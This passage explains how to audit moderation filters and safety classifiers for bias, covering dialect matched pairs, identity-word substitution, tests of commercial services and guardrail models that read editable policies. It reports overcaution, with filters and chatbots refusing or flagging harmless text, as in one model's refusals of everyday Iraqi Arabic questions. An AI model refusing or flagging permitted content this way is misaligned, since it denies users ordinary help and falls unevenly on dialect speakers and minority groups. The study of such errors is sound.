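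Typos also imitate dialect imperfectly. They can garble the word that would have triggered a flag, whereas a translation usually leaves it readable or replaces it with another word. Two texts that are equally far from the original, as measured by CLIP, may also not be equally unusual inputs for NSFW-T, which uses a different language model.

Auditors could add a second control, a casual standard English version of every prompt, to help separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. The study's harmless examples of Chicano English use "lil" and "and stuff", which are common in casual English generally. If NSFW-T also flagged casual prompts in standard English, that would still be a fault, but it would affect many more people than speakers of Chicano English.

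### Retraining with more dialect examples

Matched pairs show that a filter treats dialect differently, but not why. Kim and colleagues closed the gap by retraining with added dialect examples, which suggests that a shortage of such examples can cause it. They trained DistilBERT, the small language model underlying NSFW-T, ten times on each mix of standard and dialect prompts, starting from a different random point each time.

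| Share of dialect prompts in training | Average gap in false positive rate | Standard deviation between runs | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.47 points | 7.35 | 68.2% |
| 0.5% | 5.24 points | 6.80 | 84.6% |
| 1% | 0.12 points | 0.25 | 99.5% |
| Equal shares for all six varieties | 0.00 points | 0.00 | 99.95% |

A "group" here means either the harmless or the harmful prompts in one variety of English. The training set contained roughly 4,150 prompts, so 1% is only about 40 prompts across five dialects.

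This suggests that the bias comes from the model rather than the reference set, because every dialect prompt kept the label of its original, so no rater's view of dialect could have caused the gap. NSFW-T's own training labels could still have contributed to its errors.

The large variation between runs is further evidence against the labels as the cause of the gap. With only standard English in training, the true average gap is probably between about 6 and 17 points. All ten runs used the same kind of data and the same labelling rule, so chance in training affected how fair the filter was. Developers therefore cannot assume that a good test result will hold for the next version, even if they retrain on the same data. They could train several versions and keep the fairest, provided they confirm its fairness on new prompts.

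Developers with few dialect examples could show them to the model more often instead of collecting more. When 0.5% of the prompts were in dialect, this reduced the average gap from 5.24 to 3.00 points. Also making the model focus on the group it handled worst reduced the gap to 2.93 points. But results varied between runs, with standard deviations of 5 to 7 points, so ten runs are weak evidence that either method helps.

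Balanced training may also work less well elsewhere. The retrained models were almost perfect on standard English, whereas NSFW-T was wrong about 15.6% of the harmless prompts, so the researchers' prompts may have been unusually easy to separate. They deliberately wrote the harmless prompts as lists of keywords with camera settings, while their published examples of harmful prompts are mostly ordinary sentences. A model could learn to treat lists as safe and sentences as harmful. Because translation made some of the lists more like sentences, such a model would wrongly flag more harmless prompts in dialect without missing more harmful ones, which is the pattern the researchers found. The researchers could check this by adding harmless prompts written as full sentences.

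*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to train a model to give the African American English version of a tweet the same score it gave the standard English version. This training reduced bias in how Llama 3.1 8B rated traits such as intelligence and politeness. A developer could use the method on a safety filter without collecting new labels, but the filter would then repeat in dialect any mistake it made in standard English.

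### Dialect written by machines and by people

Kim and colleagues do not claim that their prompts represent how any community writes. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used both machine-translated and human-written pairs, which allows a check on whether a result depends on the translator. They tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. On average, these models were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American English than for mainstream English.

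Native speakers can also write the test from scratch. In *Mizan*, a benchmark of Iraqi Arabic, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 language models on questions that native speakers had written or approved. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 6 of 50 questions about understanding the dialect, while the other 26 models refused nothing. The refused questions were about everyday words, such as those for "now", "good" and "children", but the refusals cited a rule against harmful cyber content. No plausible version of that rule covers such questions, so the refusals were classifier errors.

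The evidence that dialect caused the refusals is less direct, because the questions were not matched pairs. Claude Fable 5 refused none of the 20 comparable questions in standard Arabic. But a model that refused 12% of questions in both varieties would have about an 8% chance of refusing none of those 20. A simple way to settle whether dialect was the cause would be to translate the refused questions into standard Arabic and test them again.

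Researchers can avoid invented text by using what people have already written. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 training-data filters on such texts and found that most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American English, especially in social media posts and song lyrics. These texts are more realistic than translations, but they differ in topic as well as dialect, so the result does not isolate the effect of dialect.

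The same study found that the widely used 2016 dialect model often mislabels text as African American English. Three speakers of the dialect read texts from C4 that the model had identified as African American English. Even among texts to which the model gave a probability of at least 90%, the speakers saw features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms or artists' names. The 42% removal rate for African American English in the earlier study of C4 may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for pages that were really in that dialect.

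### Errors that matched pairs cannot detect

Suppose a rule against sexual images wrongly covers any picture of a man without a shirt. A filter following that rule would block a prompt for a harmless beach scene with a shirtless man in both standard English and dialect. Because the results match, the test would not detect the error. Each dialect prompt also gets the same label as its original, so if the original is wrongly labelled harmful, the audit will count both blocks as correct.

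Matched pairs also miss rules that affect one group because of what its members write about, since both versions have the same topic. The difference between versions cannot be used directly in the formula for splitting a gap in flag rates, because that formula requires a random sample of what each group writes, and the pairs only show how the filter reacts to a chosen set of texts.

A model can treat dialects consistently and still judge toxicity poorly. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three language models rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties. The models' average consistency score was 96%, where 100% means equal accuracy in a standard language and its dialects, but they agreed with human ratings only 49% of the time. The consistency score is also less demanding than comparing ratings of the same statement across dialects.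 A model that rated half the statements correctly in each dialect would score 100%, even if it got different statements right in each.

Asking dialect speakers to label the dialect versions without seeing the originals would address part of this problem. If they judged a version more or less harmful than the original's label indicated, either the translation had changed the meaning or that label was wrong for their community. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) used labels from dialect speakers to test software that detects emotions. The best models detected too much anger and disgust in African American English.

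Sabadin and colleagues compared safety filters with individual native speakers on how accurately they separated harmful sentences from harmless lookalikes. The filters did worse in 51 of 55 combinations of filter and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the eleven languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

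## Testing whether naming a group triggers a flag

A substitution test changes only the group a sentence names, whereas a dialect test rewords the sentence and keeps its meaning. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, in which toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. Only one word differs between the sentences, so that word caused the difference in ratings.

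### How a classifier learns a name as a warning

People often attack groups by name, so words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Black" are common in abusive text. A classifier trained on that text can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse, even if every label is correct.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) searched HateXplain, a labelled collection of social media posts, for sentences containing any of 34 ordinary identity words. Annotators had labelled 85% of these sentences as hate speech. For words about Muslims the share was 97%, which leaves about 120 harmless examples out of 4,140. A classifier that flagged all 4,140 would be right 97% of the time, so training on this data would do little to teach it a subtler rule.

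As with dialect, flags caused by a shortage of harmless examples are classifier errors, provided that the annotators labelled harmless mentions correctly.

### One template, seven groups

Hartmann and colleagues illustrate the test with the sentence "Being ___ is fun". The scores below are averages across five commercial moderation services, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group named | Score | Comparison | Score | Difference |
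|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 0.42 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.06 |
| LGBTQIA+ | 0.31 | Straight | 0.25 | +0.06 |
| Jewish | 0.40 | Christian | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| Black | 0.31 | White | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Female | 0.16 | Male | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Latinx | 0.24 | White | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | −0.12 |

A difference in scores affects users only if it moves a sentence across the filter's threshold. If one filter gave these scores and blocked everything above 0.41, it would block the sentence about Muslims and pass the other ten. With a threshold of 0.5, it would pass them all.

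The choice of comparison also matters. "Being White is fun" scored almost twice as high as "Being Male is fun", perhaps because "white" is common in racist writing. The small difference between "Black" and "White" could therefore mean that both words raise the score. Adding a version that names no group, such as "Being tall is fun", would help check this.

### When a swap changes the meaning

Substitution works only if the two sentences deserve the same verdict. Hartmann and colleagues require that the words be equivalent and not insulting, and that neither create a special meaning when combined with the rest of the sentence.

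Short templates usually meet these conditions, but real posts often don't. One HateXplain post claims that Jews run the government and want to control the masses. Replacing "Jews" with "Christians" removes an antisemitic conspiracy theory, so a filter might be right to score the second version lower. In another post, someone complains about how "the Muslim world" treats Christians, and after the swap the complaint is about how the Christian world treats Christians.

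The study also uses some imperfect word pairs. It compares "trans" with "straight", although one word describes gender and the other sexual orientation, and it compares "Arabic" with "Christian". For a real post, an auditor can show each version to a separate group of reviewers and discard the pair if the groups reach different verdicts.

### The 2018 remedy and Twitter's attempt to use it

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) traced this bias to imbalances in training data. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, and used comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that people had labelled for toxicity. They tested for the bias with about 77,000 sentences made from templates, which became a standard test. To reduce it, they added harmless examples containing the identity words to weaken the link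 between those words and toxicity.

Collecting and labelling those examples costs money. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) proposes giving existing examples different weights instead and reports results comparable to those from changing the data.

Twitter tried adding examples on a larger scale. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) audited a model that the company used to avoid recommending mildly abusive tweets to people who didn't follow the person who posted them. The model did not remove tweets.

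The researchers first looked for words that predicted the filter's false positives, without choosing the words in advance. The 350 strongest predictors, out of 6,313 words, included "gay", "Muslim", "lesbian" and "Black", several slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and "racist", which people often use when objecting to racism. They also included country names and politicians' names, so the problem was not limited to identity words.

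Part of the cause was how Twitter chose tweets for labelling. Abuse is rare, so the company sampled tweets that its model already scored as abusive or that users seemed likely to report. The next model's training data therefore had a higher share of abusive uses of each word than ordinary tweets did. Yee and colleagues added about 46,000 randomly chosen tweets containing the problem words and retrained the model.

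They measured the result with a method from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). For each word, it gives the probability that a random abusive tweet without the word scores higher than a random harmless tweet with it. A value of 1 means the model always ranks the two correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The gap between the highest and lowest values fell from 0.317 to 0.264, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. But results for some words got worse, and the researchers could not find out why. The gain may have been small because nearly a fifth of the added tweets were abusive.

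### Five commercial services in 2024

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether companies had fixed these well-known faults. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to five services that websites can use to screen text:

| Service | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | API version 2017-11-27, model undisclosed |
| Google Natural Language API | Version 2, based on PaLM 2, dated August 2023 |
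| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | Version 1.0, model undisclosed |
| OpenAI moderation | text-moderation-001, dated March 2023 |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw) | v1alpha1, based on multilingual BERT |

The results describe those services as they were in 2024. OpenAI has since released a moderation model based on GPT-4o, and Microsoft is replacing Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026, as the service's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn that unversioned updates to Perspective's model have made earlier research hard to reproduce.

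The 2024 test used four English datasets. The hate in Civil Comments and HateXplain is mostly explicit, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain more implied hate, such as stereotypes and insinuations. A language model generated much of ToxiGen. Each table cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
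|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 33% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

Every service missed at least a fifth of the hateful texts in the two implied-hate datasets, and Perspective missed three quarters of those in ToxiGen. OpenAI's reported miss rate of 33% on ToxiGen may be too low, because the study also reports an accuracy of 70.3%, which would require a miss rate of about 54%.

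Perspective's good result on Civil Comments is weak evidence of general quality, because Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, also published that dataset. Perspective scored much lower on the other three datasets.

### Results by target group

To compare groups, Hartmann and colleagues used a measure from Dixon's 2018 work. It gives the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, in a sample where half the texts concern the group and half come from the whole dataset. These are the results for Civil Comments:

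| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ | 85% | 60% | 60% | 72% | 86% |
| Black | 86% | 66% | 58% | 73% | 87% |
| Muslim | 89% | 57% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Jewish | 91% | 58% | 67% | 77% | 93% |
| Asian | 92% | 72% | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Female | 95% | 61% | 73% | 79% | 94% |
| Latinx | 95% | 73% | 64% | 87% | 98% |
| Disabled | 96% | 45% | 67% | 83% | 95% |

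Four of the five services did worst on texts about LGBTQIA+ and Black people. The study's own summary ranks texts about Black people among the most accurately moderated, which doesn't fit these figures. The estimates for Latinx and Asian people are less certain, since they are based on 130 and 284 comments respectively.

Google's service was the exception. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200.

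A likely explanation is that Google's service also scores text for subjects such as "religion & belief", "health", "finance" and "firearms & weapons", which the study lists among the categories it collected. The researchers used the highest score among the categories they judged relevant. If the subject categories counted, a harmless sentence about Judaism would be flagged just for being about religion. That would fit Google's poor results for Jewish, Muslim and disabled people. Because both words concern religion, it would also explain why swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" made little difference to Google's scores, a result that puzzled the researchers. In that case, part of the 99% false positive rate they report for Google's worst group came from how they interpreted Google's scores.

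### Substitution at scale

The same researchers tested 25,738 pairs made from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores in every service and both datasets. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher than its counterpart on average, but "LGBTQ+" only 0.05, so an audit that uses only one word per group could miss most of the problem. Amazon's service showed the largest effects, for Muslim and Jewish people, and OpenAI's showed the smallest overall. Words for Asian and Latinx people often lowered the score.

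Differences were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence may already score close to 1, which leaves little room for the group's name to raise the score. Auditors looking for this bias should therefore focus on harmless sentences.

### Which words raised the score

Hartmann and colleagues also used SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributed to a score by hiding different combinations of words and recording how the score changes. In an invented example, a sentence scores 0.6 when "gay" and "proud" are both visible, 0.5 with only "gay", and 0.1 with only "proud" or with neither. Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.4 when "proud" is hidden and by 0.5 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. Adding "proud" raises the score by 0 when "gay" is hidden and by 0.1 when it is visible, so its contribution is 0.05. The two contributions add up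 to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.6.

The researchers applied this method to the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. For OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, the five strongest word groups were "gay", "kill", "Chinese", "Muslim" and "Christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 were identity words. Names of majority groups can raise scores too, since "Christians" and "Caucasian" both appeared in the lists. In hate speech that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score.

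The SHAP result supports the substitution results but is weaker evidence on its own. The researchers ran SHAP only on errors, and texts in these datasets usually concern some group, so identity words had many chances to appear. They would need to run it on correct decisions too to learn how much more these words contribute to mistakes.

### Counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and implied hate

Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by apparent cause. Counter-speech is a reply that opposes hate, often by quoting it. A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use about themselves without hostility.

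| Share of each service's false positives | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Counter-speech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed slur | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Actually hateful, in the readers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

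These are shares of mistakes, so they don't measure how often a service flags counter-speech. A service could flag every reclaimed slur it receives and still have a low share here if the datasets contain few of them. The last row shows that readers judged about one in eight of Perspective's "false positives" to be hateful, so the dataset's labels for those were probably wrong.

Implied hate accounted for 19% to 28% of the misses, depending on the service. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target group with an unusual word or spelling. Relying on familiar identity words can cause a filter to flag harmless text that contains them and miss hate that doesn't.

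### Twitch's filter and its written policy

A company's published policy makes it easier to tell which flags are errors. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) audited AutoMod, which screens live chat on the streaming site Twitch. Twitch's guidelines forbid hateful slurs but allow some otherwise forbidden words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment" when the intent is clear.

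The researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o write educational or supportive sentences around them, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. Twitch's policy allows such sentences, so the flags are mostly classifier errors. A streamer who picks the strictest setting may want tighter rules than Twitch's own, but that is a less convincing justification for the flags at the middle setting.

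The researchers picked the phrases behind the 89.5% figure by hand, so it isn't the rate for harmless mentions in general. AutoMod flagged about 2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which also concern minority groups. Certain phrases seem to trigger it, but naming a group usually doesn't.

Slurs had an even stronger effect. The researchers took 110 offensive posts without slurs that AutoMod had passed and replaced each group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod then flagged all 110. This shows that it had missed the hostility in the rest of the sentence, though the swap doesn't test fairness because it makes the posts worse. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of hateful messages overall and 6% to 7% in the two datasets of implied hate.

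### Why a chatbot's refusal is a different measurement

In the examples so far, the group's name was in the text that the filter judged. A chatbot may also react to what users say about themselves. Haq and Saldías compared stated identity with identity implied by dialect. In one version of each request, the user said "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive", and in others "White" or "Singaporean" replaced "Black". Of the two chatbots they tested, only Gemma 3 12B ever refused.

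Changing "White" to "Black" raised the probability of refusal by 7.5 percentage points, while changing it to "Singaporean" lowered it by 1.8. This is a clean substitution, because the rest of the request stayed the same. The comparison between stated and implied identity is less clean:

| How the user appeared | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Said they were Black | 630 |
| Said they were White or Singaporean (two versions together) | 848 |
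| Wrote in African American English | 116 |
| Wrote in standard English, no identity stated | 95 |
| Wrote in Singaporean English | 16 |

Each version covered about 2,200 requests. Requests that stated any of the three identities got many more evasive replies than requests that stated none. But they also contained an extra sentence about the user's job and need for help, which could have confused the model. A version that stated the job but not the race would separate the two effects.

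Haq and Saldías attribute the pattern to safety filters that react to identity words, but their own breakdown of the refusals makes this doubtful. Of 1,743 refusals, only 38 cited a policy or flatly declined. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user to "provide the full prompt". Each request ended with an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia, so asking for the rest was reasonable. The user who claimed to be White received the most outright refusals, 15 of the 38.

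A filter's flag is easier to interpret than a chatbot's refusal. The filter compares a text with set categories and returns a result that an auditor can check against the policy. A chatbot can refuse because it classifies a request as harmful, misinterprets it, or lacks information, and it may answer differently the next time. Researchers also have to define a refusal, as Haq and Saldías did with a list of phrases. A refusal rate therefore can't replace f, the flag rate, in the formula for splitting a gap. An auditor could get closer to a flag rate by counting only refusals that cite a safety rule, then checking whether the rule covers the request.

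### Classifier error or definition effect?

The table sorts these mistakes by what the filter's policy says. The right-hand column assumes that an outside standard disagrees with the rule.

| What the filter does | Classifier error if | Definition effect if |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a neutral mention of a group | The policy allows neutral mentions | The policy treats the subject itself as unsafe |
| Flags counter-speech | The policy allows people to quote hate in order to condemn it | The policy bans repeating hateful text for any reason |
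| Flags a reclaimed slur | The policy allows reclaimed use, as Twitch's sometimes does | The policy bans the word outright |
| Misses implied hate | The policy covers stereotypes and insinuation | The policy covers only slurs and threats |

Most policies allow neutral mentions of a group, so the substitution results are good evidence of classifier error. Flags on reclaimed slurs are harder to attribute to the model or the labels. Some of Twitter's false positives contained reclaimed slurs, and those flags were classifier errors because the annotators had labeled the posts as not abusive. But the keyword method could not have found harmless reclaimed uses that the annotators had also marked as abusive.

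Perspective raises a further difficulty because its score estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic. Many readers object to a reclaimed slur whoever uses it, so a high score for a comment containing one could be an accurate prediction. A website that removes the comment because of its score is defining harm by how readers are likely to react.

Sometimes the text does not contain enough information to apply the rule. Suppose a policy allows a slur only when a member of the targeted group uses it in a friendly way. Two people can post the same words, one as a joke between friends and one as an insult. A filter that receives only those words must label both posts the same way, so it will mislabel one. This is a classifier error, but more training examples cannot fix it. The company would have to give the filter the surrounding conversation, pass such posts to a person, or write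 a rule the filter can apply from the text alone.

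## Changing the definition while keeping the model

An auditor can keep the same model, narrow the definition of a category, and measure the gap between groups again. If the gap shrinks, the old definition was responsible for part of it. Retraining the filter on more dialect examples, by contrast, changes the model and keeps the definition the same.

How much work this experiment takes depends on the filter's design. With a blocklist, the auditor deletes some words and runs the shorter list on the same posts. With a trained classifier, someone has to relabel the training posts under the new definition and retrain the same kind of model, preferably several times because results vary by chance. Some guardrail models allow a limited version of the test. According to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), an operator can exempt one of Llama Guard's 14 categories but has to retrain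 the model to restructure them.

Guardrail models that take a policy in their prompt make this experiment easy, because the auditor only has to edit text. OpenAI reports that with the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard, it can update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier.

*Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a small test of this kind. The researchers tested a filter that uses a written hate-speech policy on cases about Trump voters, furries and homeless people. They removed one group from the policy's list of protected groups and relabelled the 354 hateful cases about that group as non-hateful, leaving the labels on the other 1,026 cases unchanged. A filter that follows the revised policy should stop flagging the 354 cases but still flag the 708 hateful ones about the other two groups.

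### Separating a new rule from new wording

A filter's verdicts can change when its policy changes in substance or only in wording. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested both kinds of change in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using five language models that judged records of AI agents' actions. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the model. Of the 516 changes, 515 were from unsafe to safe, so the models were clearly responding to the policy.

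But rewording a policy also changed verdicts, even though three annotators had certified that the versions meant the same thing. Repeating the original prompt changed up to 6.8% of verdicts, and moving the exceptions to the front increased that share by up to 9.1 percentage points. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from rewording, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

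An auditor therefore needs at least four runs on the same posts: two with the old policy, one with the old policy reworded, and one with the new policy. If rewording alone moves the gap by a point, a one-point improvement under the new policy is weak evidence that the new definition caused it.

The auditor also needs people to apply the new policy to a sample, to find out how many verdicts should change. Weng and colleagues drew their cases from a pool in which strict and lenient human labels differed about half the time. If their own two policies would also give different verdicts on about half the cases, the model that changed 71% of its verdicts changed too many, and the one that changed 32% changed too few.

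### Do the models follow the new text?

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, with definitions of safety that conflicted with their training. One definition made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information about a harmful subject unsafe. On prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5% on average.

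An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this. Under the original definition, the models were about as accurate without the definition in the prompt as with it, presumably because they had already learned a similar one.

The models could follow unusual rules in other circumstances. Most applied an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. When the researchers asked for prompts to be sorted into "category 1" and "category 2", without mentioning safety, the models changed their verdicts more than twice as often. This suggests that what they had learned about safety was interfering with their ability to follow the rules.

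Neutral wording is not a reliable fix, however. It raised accuracy under the first new definition from 57.5% to 68.1%. But under the second, when the models judged chatbots' answers as well as users' prompts, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is about as good as guessing. (These figures give safe and unsafe items equal weight.)

These results are compatible with those of Weng and colleagues, because a more lenient policy keeps the usual idea of harm and changes only the threshold for banning content, while Alloula and colleagues asked models to reverse what they had learned. Many fairness repairs fall between the two, such as allowing reclaimed slurs while still banning the same words as insults.

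Deleting a rule is a simpler test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a policy, deleted only the broken rules from the policy, and checked whether the filter's verdict changed to safe. The verdict changed 64% of the time for Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, and 82% when that model reasoned before answering. It changed only 36% of the time for DynaGuard-8B, a model built to read policies. Li and colleagues were introducing a competing filter, but other auditors can easily repeat the test.

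Long policies cause further trouble. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models policies averaging between 16 and 33 rules and asked them to name every rule that a conversation broke. The table shows how often a model's answer was exactly right.

| Model and method | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | The same, in invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
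| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This measure is harsh for a filter that only has to decide whether to block something, because getting one rule out of six wrong counts as a complete failure. But many fairness repairs add exceptions, and gpt-oss-safeguard handled exceptions much better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. An auditor testing a new exception should do the same.

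Some filters also choose which part of a policy to read. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that first picks the applicable policy from an editable tree, and it picked correctly in 93.1% of test cases. If an edited rule has no effect, the auditor should check whether the filter read it.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-safeguard provide little evidence about its fairness. When the larger version had to apply several policies at once, it matched the correct labels for all of them in 46.3% of cases, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The report's only fairness test measured bias in answering questions, not whether the model flags some groups' text more often.

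*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) gives more direct evidence on reclaimed slurs. It tested eight language-model systems on 300 posts that members of the relevant communities had labelled. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use affected only the systems that take their policy from the prompt, and it changed their explanations more than their decisions. All the systems did worst on language reclaimed in Black communities. If a company adds a sensible exception for reclaimed slurs, its filter could therefore still flag many of the same posts.

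Developers have started training models to follow policy edits. *SingGuard* relabels the same example under an edited policy, so that the model cannot rely on a fixed definition of what is safe. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes changing permissions, thresholds and exceptions while keeping the interaction the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) includes a score for whether a model changes its verdict on an unchanged image when a new policy requires it. Operators could run a similar test before relying on a policy change.

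### A measure that mistakes accuracy for resistance

Fine-tuning a model on the new policy is another option, but one study seems to suggest it often backfires. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, had two small models decide whether to remove or allow 500 tweets, first without a policy and then under a looser or a stricter one. Without a policy, Llama 3.1 8B allowed 127 of the tweets. It changed its decision on 48% of these when the stricter policy was in its prompt, but on only 21% after training on 1,500 examples labelled under that policy.

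Barreto and colleagues treat each unchanged decision as resistance to the policy. But their figures imply that about 99 of the 127 tweets were neither hateful nor offensive, and a rule against offensive content gives no reason to remove those. The trained model removed about 5 of the 99, and 22 of the other 28. With the prompt alone, it removed 61 tweets, at least 33 of which must have been harmless, so training probably made this model more accurate.

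A model that really does ignore new text causes a different problem, because the auditor will underestimate the definition's effect. Suppose a new definition should cut the gap in the invented example from 11 points to 4, but the filter makes only a third of the necessary changes in each group. The gap would fall to about 8.7 points, and the auditor would estimate the definition's effect at about 2.3 points instead of 7. Comparing the filter's verdicts with human judgements under the new definition would reveal the mistake.

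### Training the same models on different labels

For a classifier that learns only from examples, changing the definition means changing the labels. In *Beyond Hate* (March 2026), Herrmann, Eder and colleagues relabelled 2,030 memes from a well-known collection that had only "hateful" and "neutral" labels. The new labels separated incivility (a rude or dismissive tone) from intolerance (content that attacks groups or pluralism). The researchers then trained the same two open models under the different labelling schemes.

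| Model | Target label | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 4% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 9% | 36% |

With the intolerance labels, both models missed less of the harmful content and wrongly flagged more of the harmless content. That tradeoff may be worthwhile, but the study doesn't prove that training on the new labels caused all of it. Each row uses its own labels as the correct answers, so the test changed along with the training.

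Another comparison in the study partly avoids this problem by using the same test labels. When the task was to identify intolerance, Qwen2.5-VL was right 78% of the time after training on the "hateful" labels and 76% after training on the new ones. However, the error rates in the table imply an accuracy of about 81% instead of 76%, which matches that of a version trained on both sets of labels. LLaVA's figures are consistent, so they are better evidence.

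The labels show that the old definition left out most of the politically intolerant memes. The "hateful" and "intolerant" labels matched on 89% of all memes, and annotators had called 92% of the racist memes hateful, but only 35% of the politically intolerant ones. A rule against incivility would also remove the 13% of memes that were rude but tolerant, which a rule against intolerance would allow.

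Herrmann and colleagues do not report false positives or misses by the group a meme concerns or by who made it, so we cannot tell whether either scheme treats social groups more equally. For example, the reduction in misses could have come mostly from memes about one religion, and the new false positives mostly from memes about another. Testing this would require scoring both versions against one outside standard and reporting the results for each group.

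### Crossing the two changes

A crossed test changes the model and the definition separately, then together. Suppose the company in the invented example builds a new model and writes a new definition. It runs all four combinations of old and new on the same posts and measures the gap in flag rates for each.

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 11 points | 4 points |
| New model | 8 points | 1.5 points |

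The new model alone narrows the gap by 3 points, and the new definition alone narrows it by 7. Together they narrow it by 9.5 points, slightly less than the sum of 10. Of the remaining 1.5 points, 1 is the underlying difference and 0.5 is classifier error, because the new model makes a few mistakes under the new definition.

How much each change appears to contribute depends on which comes first. If the company changes the model first, the gap falls by 3 points, from 11 to 8, and the new definition then removes 6.5. If it changes the definition first, the gap falls by 7 points, from 11 to 4, and the new model then removes 2.5. Averaging the two orders gives:

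- model: (3 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 2.75 points
- definition: (7 + 6.5) ÷ 2 = 6.75 points

With the 1.5 points left over, these add up to 11. SHAP uses the same kind of averaging to divide a score among words.

The average is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it can be a poor guide to what to change next. Suppose instead that the new model alone reduced the gap to 5 points, the new definition alone to 4, and both together to 3. The model would account for 6 points if it were changed first and 1 if it were changed second, for an average of 3.5. A company that had already adopted the new definition would gain only 1 point from the new model. Auditors should therefore publish all four gaps, the averages, and each group's error rates for every combination, measured against the same outside standard.

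### Choosing a remedy

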